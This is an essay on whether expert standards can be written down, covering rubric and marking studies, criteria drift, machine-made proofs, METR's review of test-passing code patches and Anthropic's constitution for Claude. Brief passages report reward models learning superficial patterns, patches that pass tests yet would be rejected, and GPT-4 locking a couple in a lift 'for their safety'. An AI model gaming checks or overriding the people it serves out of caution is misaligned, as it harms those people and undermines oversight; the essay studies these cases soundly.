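Requests for professional work can leave out the point that matters most. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) collects 223 tasks where this happens, most of them from real incidents. One task asks for a performance plan for an employee with certain failings, and the employee turns out to be a protected whistleblower. Maloo wrote the missing points into the scoring rubrics, and practitioners checked the expert reasoning behind them. The best of 16 models met the mandatory criteria on only 27.9 per cent of the tasks, yet the same models explained the relevant ideas correctly when asked about them directly. Both the experts and the models could put these points into words. Maloo left them out of the requests on purpose, so the figure doesn't show how often real clients omit such points.

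### Four tests

Each reason predicts something different about what happens when an investigator goes back to the experts.

| Why the condition is missing | What the investigator does | Result that points to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated it | Asks again, with a failed piece of work on the table | The expert names a condition that a stranger can apply |
| Experts share it but lack the words | Has several experts judge the same work separately and give reasons | Their verdicts agree, but their reasons differ or don't let a stranger reach the same verdicts |
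| Experts do not share it | Has the same experts judge the same work again some weeks later | Each repeats their own verdicts and they still contradict one another |
| It forms during the work | Collects criteria before the experts see any work, and again afterwards | The criteria change, and how they change depends on which work the experts saw |

The repeat judgment matters because two people who disagree may share a standard and apply it carelessly. Imagine editors who choose between pairs of drafts and pick the wrong one, by their own standard, once in twenty times. If the slips are random, an editor's choices on two occasions will match with probability

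0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

If an editor repeats 90 per cent of their own choices, a second editor with the same standard and the same carelessness would match them about 90 per cent of the time. Agreement between editors should therefore be compared with each editor's agreement with themselves. If editors repeat 90 per cent of their own choices but match only 65 per cent of each other's, they have different standards. If both figures are 65 per cent, the editors may be careless or their standards may be changing, and we can't tell which from these figures. Editors who remember their earlier choices will look more consistent than they are, so they should repeat the task some weeks later. Schools and universities have this problem with marking. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-as-Judge in Education* that studies consistently find markers giving different scores to identical work, sometimes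 the same marker at different times, even with a detailed rubric.

An editor who adds a criterion after reading some drafts may have formed it while reading, or may have been reminded of something they already believed. One way to tell is to give two similar groups of editors different drafts. If both groups end up with the same criteria, the editors probably held them already. If the groups end up with different criteria, and keep them after seeing each other's drafts, the standard formed during the work.

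### University marking

University teachers are a good group to test because they have judged a lot of work, they know what a criterion is, and many institutions require them to publish their criteria in advance.

The education researcher Sadler (1989) writes in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* that teachers often find it hard to describe exactly what they are looking for but have little difficulty recognising a fine performance. This sounds like a shared standard without words, though Sadler also collected more than 50 criteria for judging writing from published sources, including accuracy, audience, voice and wording. Published lists usually have seven to ten. Some of the 50 are vague (he asks what exactly "flair" means), but most are ordinary words that teachers understand.

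Much of the standard, then, is hard to state because it contains too many criteria to list at once. According to Sadler, a competent marker attends to a few *manifest* criteria while the rest stay *latent* until a piece of work breaks one of them. Nobody puts "the essay must not change subject halfway" on a criteria sheet, because essays hardly ever do. When one does, the marker notices at once and can say what is wrong. Asking markers about the standard again while they look at that essay would bring out this part of it.

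Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, described cases that are harder to explain this way. Markers who score each criterion separately and add up the scores often find that the total contradicts their view of the whole. They may consider an essay brilliant though it does not excel on every criterion, or mediocre though it does well on each. Many then quietly adjust the separate scores to fit their overall judgment. Sometimes the marker can name the criterion missing from the list, but in other cases, Sadler reports, the work has a quality that the marker can neither name nor ignore.

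He thinks some of these qualities may be impossible to put into words even in principle, and cites Polanyi. He gives no example of a quality that someone tried hard to describe and couldn't. His observations come from conversations with academics, and he doesn't count how often each thing happened.

An intermediate possibility is that the markers have words for all the qualities but not for how they combine. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and the criteria in any pair may interact. For example, originality may count for little unless the argument is also sound. Neat presentation can't make up for barely addressing the question, though it could under a weighted sum of scores. Sadler suggests that markers may not know their own rule for combining criteria, and may use different rules at different grades. An investigator could perhaps infer the rule from their verdicts, as Goldberg did with the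 psychologists, but a marker asked for a criteria sheet could not supply it.

Sadler says that markers often agree on the overall grade but differ substantially on the separate criteria. This seems to fit the table's prediction for a shared standard that is hard to put into words, but he points out that it could also happen because totals bunch in the middle. Suppose a marker gives each of five criteria a score from 1 to 5. Only one set of scores adds up to 25, but 381 sets add up to 15, so two markers who agree about very little can easily both arrive at 15. Agreement on a total is therefore poor evidence of a shared standard unless the markers judged the whole work before they scored its parts.

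*Let's Stop the Pretence of Consistent Marking* (2016) examined what experienced markers notice in student work. Sue Bloxham and colleagues worked with 24 experienced assessors from British universities, six each in psychology, nursing, chemistry and history. The six in each subject considered the same five pieces of student work. The researchers drew out each assessor's own distinctions, rather than supplying a list of criteria, by using a form of the repertory grid, an interview method that asks people how some items resemble one another and differ from the rest. Each assessor then scored the five pieces on the distinctions they had drawn.

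Bloxham and colleagues found that almost none of 20 pieces of student work received the same rank from all six of its assessors, and some were ranked top by one assessor and bottom by another. The assessors also differed in which qualities they noticed, how important they considered each quality, and how highly they scored the same piece on the same quality. The researchers concluded that variation is inevitable in judgments this complex, and that universities should tell students so.

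If the assessors had shared a standard that they couldn't express, their rankings should have agreed even though their reasons differed. So the study counts against the idea that experts all recognise the same quality and only lack the words for it. How strongly it does so depends on how different the pieces were. If six people put five equally good pieces in random order, any given piece has about a 52 per cent chance of coming top for somebody and bottom for somebody else. Reversals like this can therefore occur when assessors share a standard but the pieces are too close in quality to separate. The assessors also ranked the work only once, so the study can't distinguish different standards from unsteady ones. The differences in what they noticed are harder to explain in these ways.

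### Rubrics written by professionals

Companies that test AI models have recently paid many professionals to write down what a good answer contains. For *PRBench* (2025), Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues recruited 182 people qualified in law or finance, who wrote 1,100 tasks based on their work. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria with weights from −10 to 10, where a negative weight penalises a fault. A second expert reviewed and edited each task. An independent expert then marked each criterion in the finished rubrics "agree" or "disagree". Agreement was 93.9 per cent.

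There are 19,356 criteria, or nearly 18 per rubric, so the independent expert objected to about one criterion in each. This is good evidence that the listed criteria are sound and that lawyers and financiers don't each have their own idea of a good answer. It doesn't show that the lists are complete, because the independent expert judged only the criteria already listed, and agreement would be just as high if half of a rubric's criteria were deleted. The lists may well be thorough, though, since the instructions asked writers to cover every aspect of a perfect response and the reviewing expert could add to them.

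Sadler proposed a test for whether a list of criteria is complete. The list is sufficient if nobody can find or invent either an outstanding piece of work that fails to excel on some of the criteria or a piece that is strong on all of them but still not good. A developer could run this test by paying lawyers to try to write bad answers that earn full marks.

Akyürek and colleagues also had pairs of experts grade the same model responses on 101 tasks, and here they agreed less. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that would occur by luck:

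κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the share of verdicts on which the two graders agree and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. The experts' kappa was 0.589. If each expert had judged half of the criteria to be met, *p_e* would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.589 would mean that they disagreed on about one verdict in five. The writers were told to make each criterion objective enough for most readers to agree on. So two professionals can accept the same sentence as part of the standard and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. The best model judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.605), which makes it hard to say how much better a judge could do.

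A rubric can also contain the right criteria and give them the wrong importance. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for office work and half for technical computer tasks. For each task they had a panel of five judges vote on whether each criterion was essential. If *n* of the *N* judges say yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is

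CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

which runs from −1 to 1. Four votes out of five give 0.6. They then checked whether the criteria with higher ratios also had larger weights, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The panel rated every criterion alike in 12 of the rubrics, so no correlation could be calculated for those. In the other 48, the correlation between the rubric's weights and the panel's ratings averaged 0.195. It was negative in 10, where the rubric tended to give more credit for things the panel thought less essential. Under the average rubric, an answer could fail the most lightly weighted of the criteria the panel endorsed and still keep 95 per cent of the score.

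The judges were simulated, so the result doesn't show that a fifth of experts don't know their own priorities. For each task, GPT-5.5 invented five expert profiles, such as an emergency medical director or a documentation auditor, from the task instructions alone. Where the panel and the author disagree, the author may have weighted the rubric badly, or may know something about the job that the instructions don't mention. Some of the negative correlations may also be due to chance, since the average is close to zero and five votes are a coarse measure. The finding is still a reason to doubt weights that one person has written down, and it fits Simon's observation about the Milwaukee playground budget. A quick way to test whether the ten authors meant their weights would be to show them two answers, one better on the heavily weighted criterion and the other better on the "essential" one.

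### Criteria that change during grading

The rubrics discussed so far were finished before anyone used them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people write criteria and grade at the same time. Nine people who built products with language models each had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of automatic checks for a model's output, using a tool called EvalGen. The model had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each one. EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants edited them and marked outputs good or bad, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their marks.

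Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions reflected what they wanted, and one said that the tool cured writer's block. So part of what they wanted had gone unsaid until a suggestion brought it out. But a plausible suggestion can also persuade people that they already wanted it.

Other criteria changed as participants graded outputs. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, both decided it was enough if most were. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading.

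Participants also disagreed about hashtags, although every one of them had a criterion against hashtags in the output. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character and suited only one of them. Asking the two whether they agreed with the criterion would not have revealed this difference, which is another reason for caution about figures like the 93.9 per cent.

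Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this with courts, which keep refining rules as new cases arise. But nine people working on one small task for less than an hour can't establish that the criteria would have stayed unsettled. The participants who changed "all" to "most" may also have still believed that proper nouns were best, and lowered their demand after seeing what the model could do.

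Later studies confirm the drift and suggest that it is more varied. *Attune*, a scoring tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), derives criteria from a set of texts and lets users revise them. One user, whose criteria included blood loss, added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more serious for a child. This user was reminded of a medical fact rather than forming a new standard. Another user added criteria for grammatical errors and opening hooks after reading essays in which they seemed to matter. The grammar criterion was surely another reminder, but the essays could have created the preference for hooks.

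Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked experts, lay users and five language models for criteria on tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching, first when they had read only the request and again when they had seen a model's response. The criteria changed between the two points in this study too. But the experts wrote many of theirs after reading only the request, typically to prevent a misconception, which suggests that much of an expert's standard exists before there is any work to judge.

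After seeing the responses, the three sources became more alike, because they all wrote criteria about features in the text in front of them. The responses may have reminded everyone of the same requirements, or they may have narrowed everyone's attention. Szymanski and colleagues warn that models in particular may overfit their criteria to flawed responses. The people still read critically, with experts adding criteria in response to errors and lay users in response to gaps. But no one will write a criterion for a fault that everyone overlooks in the sample.

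Sadler noted in 1989 that teachers, too, like to read some of the scripts before giving any marks, and that what they count as excellent or barely satisfactory depends on the range they find. *ValiAssist* (2026), a tool for checking automatic feedback on students' programs, also starts from examples. Instructors show what they want on actual examples, and the tool proposes criteria for them to correct. The instructors found this easier than stating abstract criteria first, but they still had to check how the proposed criteria would apply to other cases, and over time the criteria could pile up and contradict one another.

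### Deliberating about ends

Some philosophers would say that these graders were behaving normally. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what promotes our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. The title of Aurel Kolnai's 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends", contradicts this. David Wiggins, in "Deliberation and Practical Reason", published in the 1970s, thought that readers had taken Aristotle too narrowly, because the Greek phrase for "what promotes the end" can include what the end would consist of. On this reading, deliberation also includes working out what would count as achieving the end.

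Wiggins's examples include wanting a satisfying profession, an interesting holiday or an amusing evening. His argument can be set out like this:

1. People often start with only a vague description of what they want, such as an amusing evening.
2. They can't look for means yet, because the description doesn't settle what the means should bring about.
3. So they have to decide what would count as an amusing evening for these people tonight.
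4. Looking for means may send them back to that decision. If the comedy they chose has no seats left, they may conclude that what they really wanted was to talk, and go to dinner.
5. So there was no complete description of the end for anyone to state at the beginning.

A sceptic can reply that the description did exist, as facts about what would amuse these people, and that they discovered it in stages. This is plausible for the evening but less so for the profession. Someone who becomes a nurse will probably come to care about things they would not have cared about as a sculptor. Before they choose, there may be no fact about which life would satisfy them. With goals like this, an investigator who carefully studies a person's earlier choices can end up with an accurate account of something the person no longer wants.

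However, people can settle a goal late and still be able to state it. Once the friends decide on dinner, they can write down the time, the place and the most they want to spend, and a stranger could check whether they got it. The two participants who changed their minds about proper nouns stated the new rule as easily as the old one. When people settle a goal late, a developer mostly needs to ask them again after they have seen some results, which would not help if they couldn't put the goal into words.

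This reply doesn't rule out tacit knowledge entirely. The friends recognised that dinner was a better version of their evening than a second-choice play, but they may be unable to explain how they knew. Sadler called the knowledge of when to use a criterion and when to set it aside "metacriteria", and he thought students acquire it mainly by judging work alongside an experienced marker. A person can therefore state each decision without being able to state what guided it.

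The decision also settles only the case at hand, so an editor who has decided how this article should open still has to decide how next month's should. Wiggins saw no reason to expect a person's concerns to form a complete and consistent system that would supply the answers to new cases. If a rubric covers a single task, its author can look at some attempts, decide what they want and write it down. But a constitution has to cover requests that nobody has made yet, and if Wiggins is right, even a very articulate author could not finish writing it in advance.

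## What happened when machines could meet the stated goal in mathematics and software?

Nobody could finish such a constitution in advance. Mathematicians and programmers seemed to have finished their own written standards long ago, but once AI systems could meet those standards, many found that they still did not have what they wanted. A proof is correct if every step follows from the ones before it, and a software repair is usually judged to work if the software then passes its tests. A program can check either, so an AI system can learn from its own attempts, as AlphaZero did from the results of its chess games.

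### Proofs that a computer accepts

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If people have stated the theorem correctly, they can rely on the proof without reading it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an internal system had solved a problem open for roughly 90 years. The proof shows that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity, a point at which the smooth motion breaks down. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the company used 10,000 AI agents and took 88 hours. More proofs followed in November, all with Lean versions. Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, with heavy help from AI, proved a similar breakdown for the Euler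 equations, which leave out friction. Alpöge and one of those colleagues, Tristan Buckmaster, proved it for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force on the fluid. Alpöge also used an AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which implies the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers.

The three November proofs are equally good by the explicit test, but the mathematician Terence Tao ranked them by how "digested" they were in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He put the Euler proof first because people can read it. The Navier–Stokes proof came second because, although people can read it and see its general strategy, somebody still has to write it up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it exists only as Lean code, about 17 million lines according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意*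 (2026). So mathematicians had a standard that the test left out, and at least one of them could apply it easily.

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe this standard by distinguishing two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An *intelligible* proof shows mathematicians why the statement is true, through ideas they can grasp, explain to other experts, connect with what they already know and use to make further progress. A good proof has to be both. They conclude that AI has not really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That is an odd way to put it, since the question was whether the equations can break down, and the proof settles that. Their point is more convincing as a claim about what else mathematicians wanted from a proof.

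Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) said that a theorem about singularities would not much change the work of engineers and weather forecasters, who already simulate fluids well. The problem mattered to mathematicians as a source of further advances, and he feared that a mainly AI-generated solution would spoil it for that purpose.

### Thurston on understanding

The topologist William Thurston had argued in 1994, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that the work of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one part of it. His examples included the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston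 thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to understand why it was true.

Thurston's other example involved no computer. As a young man he proved a series of results about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the field, although plenty remained to be done. He decided that he had been giving people answers when they wanted understanding. He understood his own proofs, but the rest of the community lacked that understanding. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more effort on teaching others the background they needed.

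Mathematicians also want proofs. De Toffoli and Duede recall that in 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used one of Thurston's theorems as a warning. Thurston had supplied a great insight without complete proofs, which they thought could be a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" for others.

De Toffoli and Duede also quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for the Navier–Stokes problem. On its page about the problem, the institute explains that a proof matters because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". So the institute had already put the goal of understanding in writing, but that goal was not part of any check that a computer could run.

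### A conference adds a test

Theoretical computer scientists, who also publish theorems, have tried to add understanding to their written standard. The main attempt is at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone would study it. Such authors probably could not answer questions about their result, which matters because the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other.

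The committee adopted these rules as experiments:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names.
- The organisers post every submission publicly.
- Authors must submit a video in which at least one of them explains the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, and should disclose how they did.

The limit of five is meant to control the number of submissions. The conference received about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665.

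The video covers what a Lean check does not. STOC asks for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes, with an author visible, that covers the problem and its relevance, the main results in context, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits, so a paper with a correct proof of an important theorem can still be rejected. This is a considerable change in what counts as success.

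These instructions state the goal about as fully as a good rubric would. A program could check the length of the video, but only somebody who knows the field can judge whether the speaker understands the proof. The video is also only a proxy for understanding, because an author could memorise an explanation that an AI system wrote, as Ryle's chess pupil memorised the maxims, and viewers cannot question a recording. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, suggest that mathematics departments hire through talks, discussion and oral examination, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. An examiner can ask a question that the candidate has not prepared for.

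Even an excellent video shows only that the author understands, which Thurston found was not enough. But other people can sometimes supply the understanding later. After OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied it with several experts and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Scott Aaronson reports on his blog that in late October she gave two whiteboard talks explaining the proof, and that she probably understands it as well as anyone.

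### What young mathematicians wanted

If mathematicians only wanted understanding, they should be happy to explain the machines' proofs. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey that asked graduate students and postdoctoral researchers about this possibility. It received 268 anonymous responses from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026, almost all of them before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems. About 70 per cent of those who answered said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

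The researchers asked respondents whether they would still want a career in mathematics if its main creative task became "proof digestion", defined as everything between checking a proof formally and the community's deep understanding of it, such as giving talks, writing surveys and contributing to textbooks. Over half said no, according to DeepTech. The researchers also asked for respondents' favourite aspects of mathematics. Solving problems came third, behind understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty.

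These answers seem to conflict, because people who most value deep understanding turned down a job devoted to it. Money may explain this. One respondent found it hard to imagine anyone funding proof digestion on a large scale, and feared that the people promoting the idea mostly have tenure already. If respondents were judging the job as a career, their answers are weak evidence of what makes a proof good.

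Another explanation is that reading a proof may give a different kind of understanding from finding one. One respondent compared an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. The respondent can walk across and trust every plank, but has never touched the rock of the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. The respondent added that nobody rederives every proof, but that before AI one could usually find and ask a person who had worked it out. The respondent put what is missing into words fairly well.

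A third possibility is that mathematicians want different things. One respondent was relaxed about AI because "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." In *Navigating the AI crisis*, a blog post for students, the mathematician Tarik Aougab (2026) describes colleagues who care about truth above all and are content for a machine to produce it. He disagrees, because he considers mathematics a human practice by definition. Describing these views in more detail would not turn them into one standard.

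The survey cannot show how common each view is. Brandenberger and colleagues circulated the form through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and they call the result an informal temperature check. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer.

### Patches that pass the tests

Software offers better measurements, because researchers can ask the maintainers of open-source projects, who review each proposed change, or patch, and either merge it or request changes. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from such projects. For each task, the AI system receives a report of a problem and writes a patch, which a program then tests.

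METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared automatic tests with human review. In 2025 its staff reviewed one model's patches for 18 tasks that were much harder than those in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tests had passed 265 of these patches. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

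The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 per cent merge rate therefore scores 50 per cent. The models' adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

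The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Whether a project could add the missing requirement to its tests depends on the reason:

| Reason for rejection | What was wrong | Could a program check for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch did not fix the problem, or had bugs | Yes, once somebody thinks of the case that fails |
| Breaks other code | The patch caused a failure elsewhere | Yes, by testing the part that broke |
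| Code quality: conventions | The code did not follow the project's standards | Often, with a program that checks style |
| Code quality: readability | The code was verbose or awkward | Only through a proxy, such as the number of lines |

Many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style, according to the technology site The Decoder. Tests could have caught these errors. Someone has to foresee an error to test for it in advance, but a maintainer who has just found a bug can usually write a test for it straight away. The tests lacked this kind of requirement only because nobody had stated it.

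Some of the quality complaints were probably just as easy to state. METR placed the patches in old versions of the projects, where the usual automatic checks were not running, so the maintainers may have had to point out problems that a program normally catches. METR also asked them to ignore the ordinary requirement that a patch include its own tests, which projects often write down but the benchmark leaves out.

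Readability is harder to test. A limit on the number of lines would catch some verbose patches but also reject some that need their length. Still, a maintainer can say "this repeats a function we already have", and another programmer or a model can act on it. METR suspects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. If so, this part of the standard can be put into words even though no test can check it. The models also improved at code quality. Claude 4 Opus barely beat its predecessor at getting patches merged, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, made most of its gains in code quality.

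METR gives several reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The study covered three projects and no model newer than 2025. The maintainers' merge rates seemed to be rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but when METR counted only the best model of each period, the difference was much smaller and could easily be due to chance.

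Tests can also be too strict. In *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, OpenAI notes that programmers write a patch's tests to check one particular change, so a different but equally good solution may fail them. METR found little sign of this when maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, as they would have accepted a patch for only one of those problems.

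The rejected human patches may be the best sign of a standard that nobody could write down. The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, yet the maintainers who reviewed them for METR rejected about 15. On average, they rated the human patches as 90 per cent of the way to acceptance, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. Maintainers may not share a standard for these, or the standard may have changed since the projects merged the patches. METR gave each patch to only one maintainer, so its results can't show whether two would have agreed.

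### A hidden tacit goal, or an ordinary one that came free?

One reading of these cases is that mathematicians said they wanted proofs and programmers said they wanted working code, but both really had a tacit goal that they could not put into words. Another is that the missing goal was ordinary, and nobody bothered to state it because producing a proof or a patch used to achieve it too.

The mathematical cases mostly support the second reading. According to De Toffoli and Duede, logical proof and intelligible proof used to go together because people had to understand the main ideas behind a theorem before they could write out a long and intricate proof of it. A committee that rewarded the proof therefore also rewarded the understanding. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann, quoted in DeepTech, says that until the end of August 2026 universities hired and promoted people mainly according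 to who had proved a theorem first. Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, writes in *Slow Maths* (2026) that mathematicians had raced to publish without taking time to reflect on the purpose of their work.

When machines met the stated goal but left out something people valued, people could say what was missing. Thurston had described it 32 years earlier, and STOC turned it into instructions for a video within weeks of OpenAI's announcement. This seems to be the simplest of the four reasons why a condition can be missing from a rubric. Mathematicians wanted more than correctness even before the machine proofs. In the tasks that Spangher and colleagues studied, checking whether an answer was correct barely helped to predict which one the asker accepted.

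Patches may have worked in a similar way. A person who repaired a program had usually read the surrounding code, knew the project's conventions and would be available to answer questions later, so the test suite did not need to check for any of this.

The second reading also shows a weakness in relying on a test because it has always worked. In the earlier calculation about choosing drafts, the correlation between the checklist score and quality stayed at 0.7 however the drafts were produced. But the correlation between having a proof and understanding it depended on who was doing the proving. It was high for people and can be low for a machine that finds proofs in another way, so a century of good experience with the test did not guarantee it would work for machines. A developer can look for goals like this before a machine meets the test by asking what a person must have known to pass it.

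The first reading still has some support. "Understanding" is easy to name, but judging whether somebody has it takes an expert, who may not be able to explain the verdict. De Toffoli and Duede's conditions help, because we can at least check whether other mathematicians go on to use the ideas in a proof. But that check may take years, so nobody could use it to decide on a paper by February.

Beauty is a stronger candidate for a tacit goal, and the young mathematicians placed it near the top of their list. Since many proofs are ugly, it can't have gone unstated because every proof had it. Mathematicians have always had to judge it separately, yet neither the Lean check nor the STOC instructions include a condition for it. Choosing a problem worth solving also takes separate judgment. The STOC instructions ask authors to explain why their results are interesting, but don't state what would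 make them so. The Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau expects this kind of taste to become the ability that machines can least replace, DeepTech reports. Nobody in these debates seems to have tried very hard to write out what makes a proof beautiful or a problem worthwhile, so these goals might be tacit or merely unwritten.

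## Can a goal that nobody can state still be given to a machine?

A developer who wants a machine to write paragraphs an editor would like may not need to know first whether the editor's standard is tacit. People who recognise good work can pass on a standard without stating all of it. They can give examples, name the goal and rely on the reader to know what the name means, write part of the standard into a rubric, or check the part they can state and judge the rest themselves.

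### Examples and recorded choices

An editor who can't say what makes a paragraph good can still collect good ones or pick the better of two drafts. A learning system then searches for a standard that fits those choices, but usually many different standards fit them.

Suppose the system measures only the brevity *b* and plainness *p* of each paragraph, and gives it the reward

R = w₁b + w₂p

where the weights represent how much the editor cares about each. The editor prefers a paragraph with b = 2 and p = 2 to one with b = 1 and p = 1. This choice fits an editor who cares only about brevity, one who cares only about plainness, and any mixture of the two. If the shorter draft in every pair is also the plainer one, thousands more choices will not tell these editors apart. A system that has settled on brevity will seem to have learned the standard until it meets a short, ornate paragraph.

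*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper about teaching robots, uses a reward of this form and addresses cases where the teaching leaves some features underspecified. It proposes using patterns in the teaching data to identify these features and choose what to ask the teacher next. In the editor's case, it would be useful to ask whether a short, ornate paragraph (b = 2, p = 1) is better than a long, plain one (b = 1, p = 2). If the editor chooses the short one, w₁ is larger than w₂.

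Such questions only help with features that somebody has thought to measure. If the editor cares about rhythm, questions about brevity and plainness will not reveal that. A neural network can find its own features, but it can then fit the same choices in more ways. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a reward learned from comparisons differs from the original only by a constant factor. The guarantee covers the sequences of actions that the system learned from, but the editor needs a standard for paragraphs that nobody has written yet.

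A system that predicts every choice may have learned to copy the judge's mistakes too. Goldberg's formula was slightly more accurate than the psychologists it imitated because it left out their random lapses, but it could not have left out a mistake they all made consistently. If the editor always favours drafts that open with a quotation, the system will learn to open with quotations. Goldberg could compare the ratings with the diagnoses, but no similar check can show whether the quotations are a bad habit or part of what the editor means by good. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial patterns such as length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who made the choices.

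### Words that rely on the reader

The instruction "Write this tactfully" gives no examples or conditions. Like "the joke is funny", it works only for a reader who already has the relevant know-how, but such a reader can apply it to situations the writer never imagined.

Anthropic relies on this in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, which replaced a list of standalone principles. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company says that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways to use good judgment in new situations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an unexplained rule can backfire. If training taught Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turned to emotional topics, even when this did not serve the person, Claude might become a model that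 cares more about covering itself than about helping.

The constitution leaves many ethical words undefined on purpose. Askell and colleagues want such a word to mean "whatever it normally does when used in that context", and Claude to draw on how people use and argue about it. They are less interested in moral theory than in Claude "knowing how to actually be ethical in a specific context", because many people who know little theory handle real situations wisely. Ryle made a similar point about clever cooks who had never considered any general truths about cooking. A writer for Lawfare connects the approach with *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom.

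The constitution also asks Claude to respect "background desiderata", standards that a user might not mention even when asked to explain their goals. For example, someone who wants a program fixed probably wants it to stay in the same programming language, and could easily have said so.

This approach makes the model's behaviour harder to check. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that good judgment adapts to new situations but is less predictable and transparent than clear rules, which make violations easier to identify. They therefore keep a few absolute prohibitions for cases where mistakes would be very harmful, such as giving serious help to a biological weapons attack.

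A model's explanation of tact would not show that it applies the word as the writer meant, since Ryle's weak chess player could also recite the maxims. To find that out, somebody has to look at what the model does in particular cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical harm or also include harm to feelings and reputations, and might switch unpredictably between the two. The researchers told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during an imagined lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their safety.

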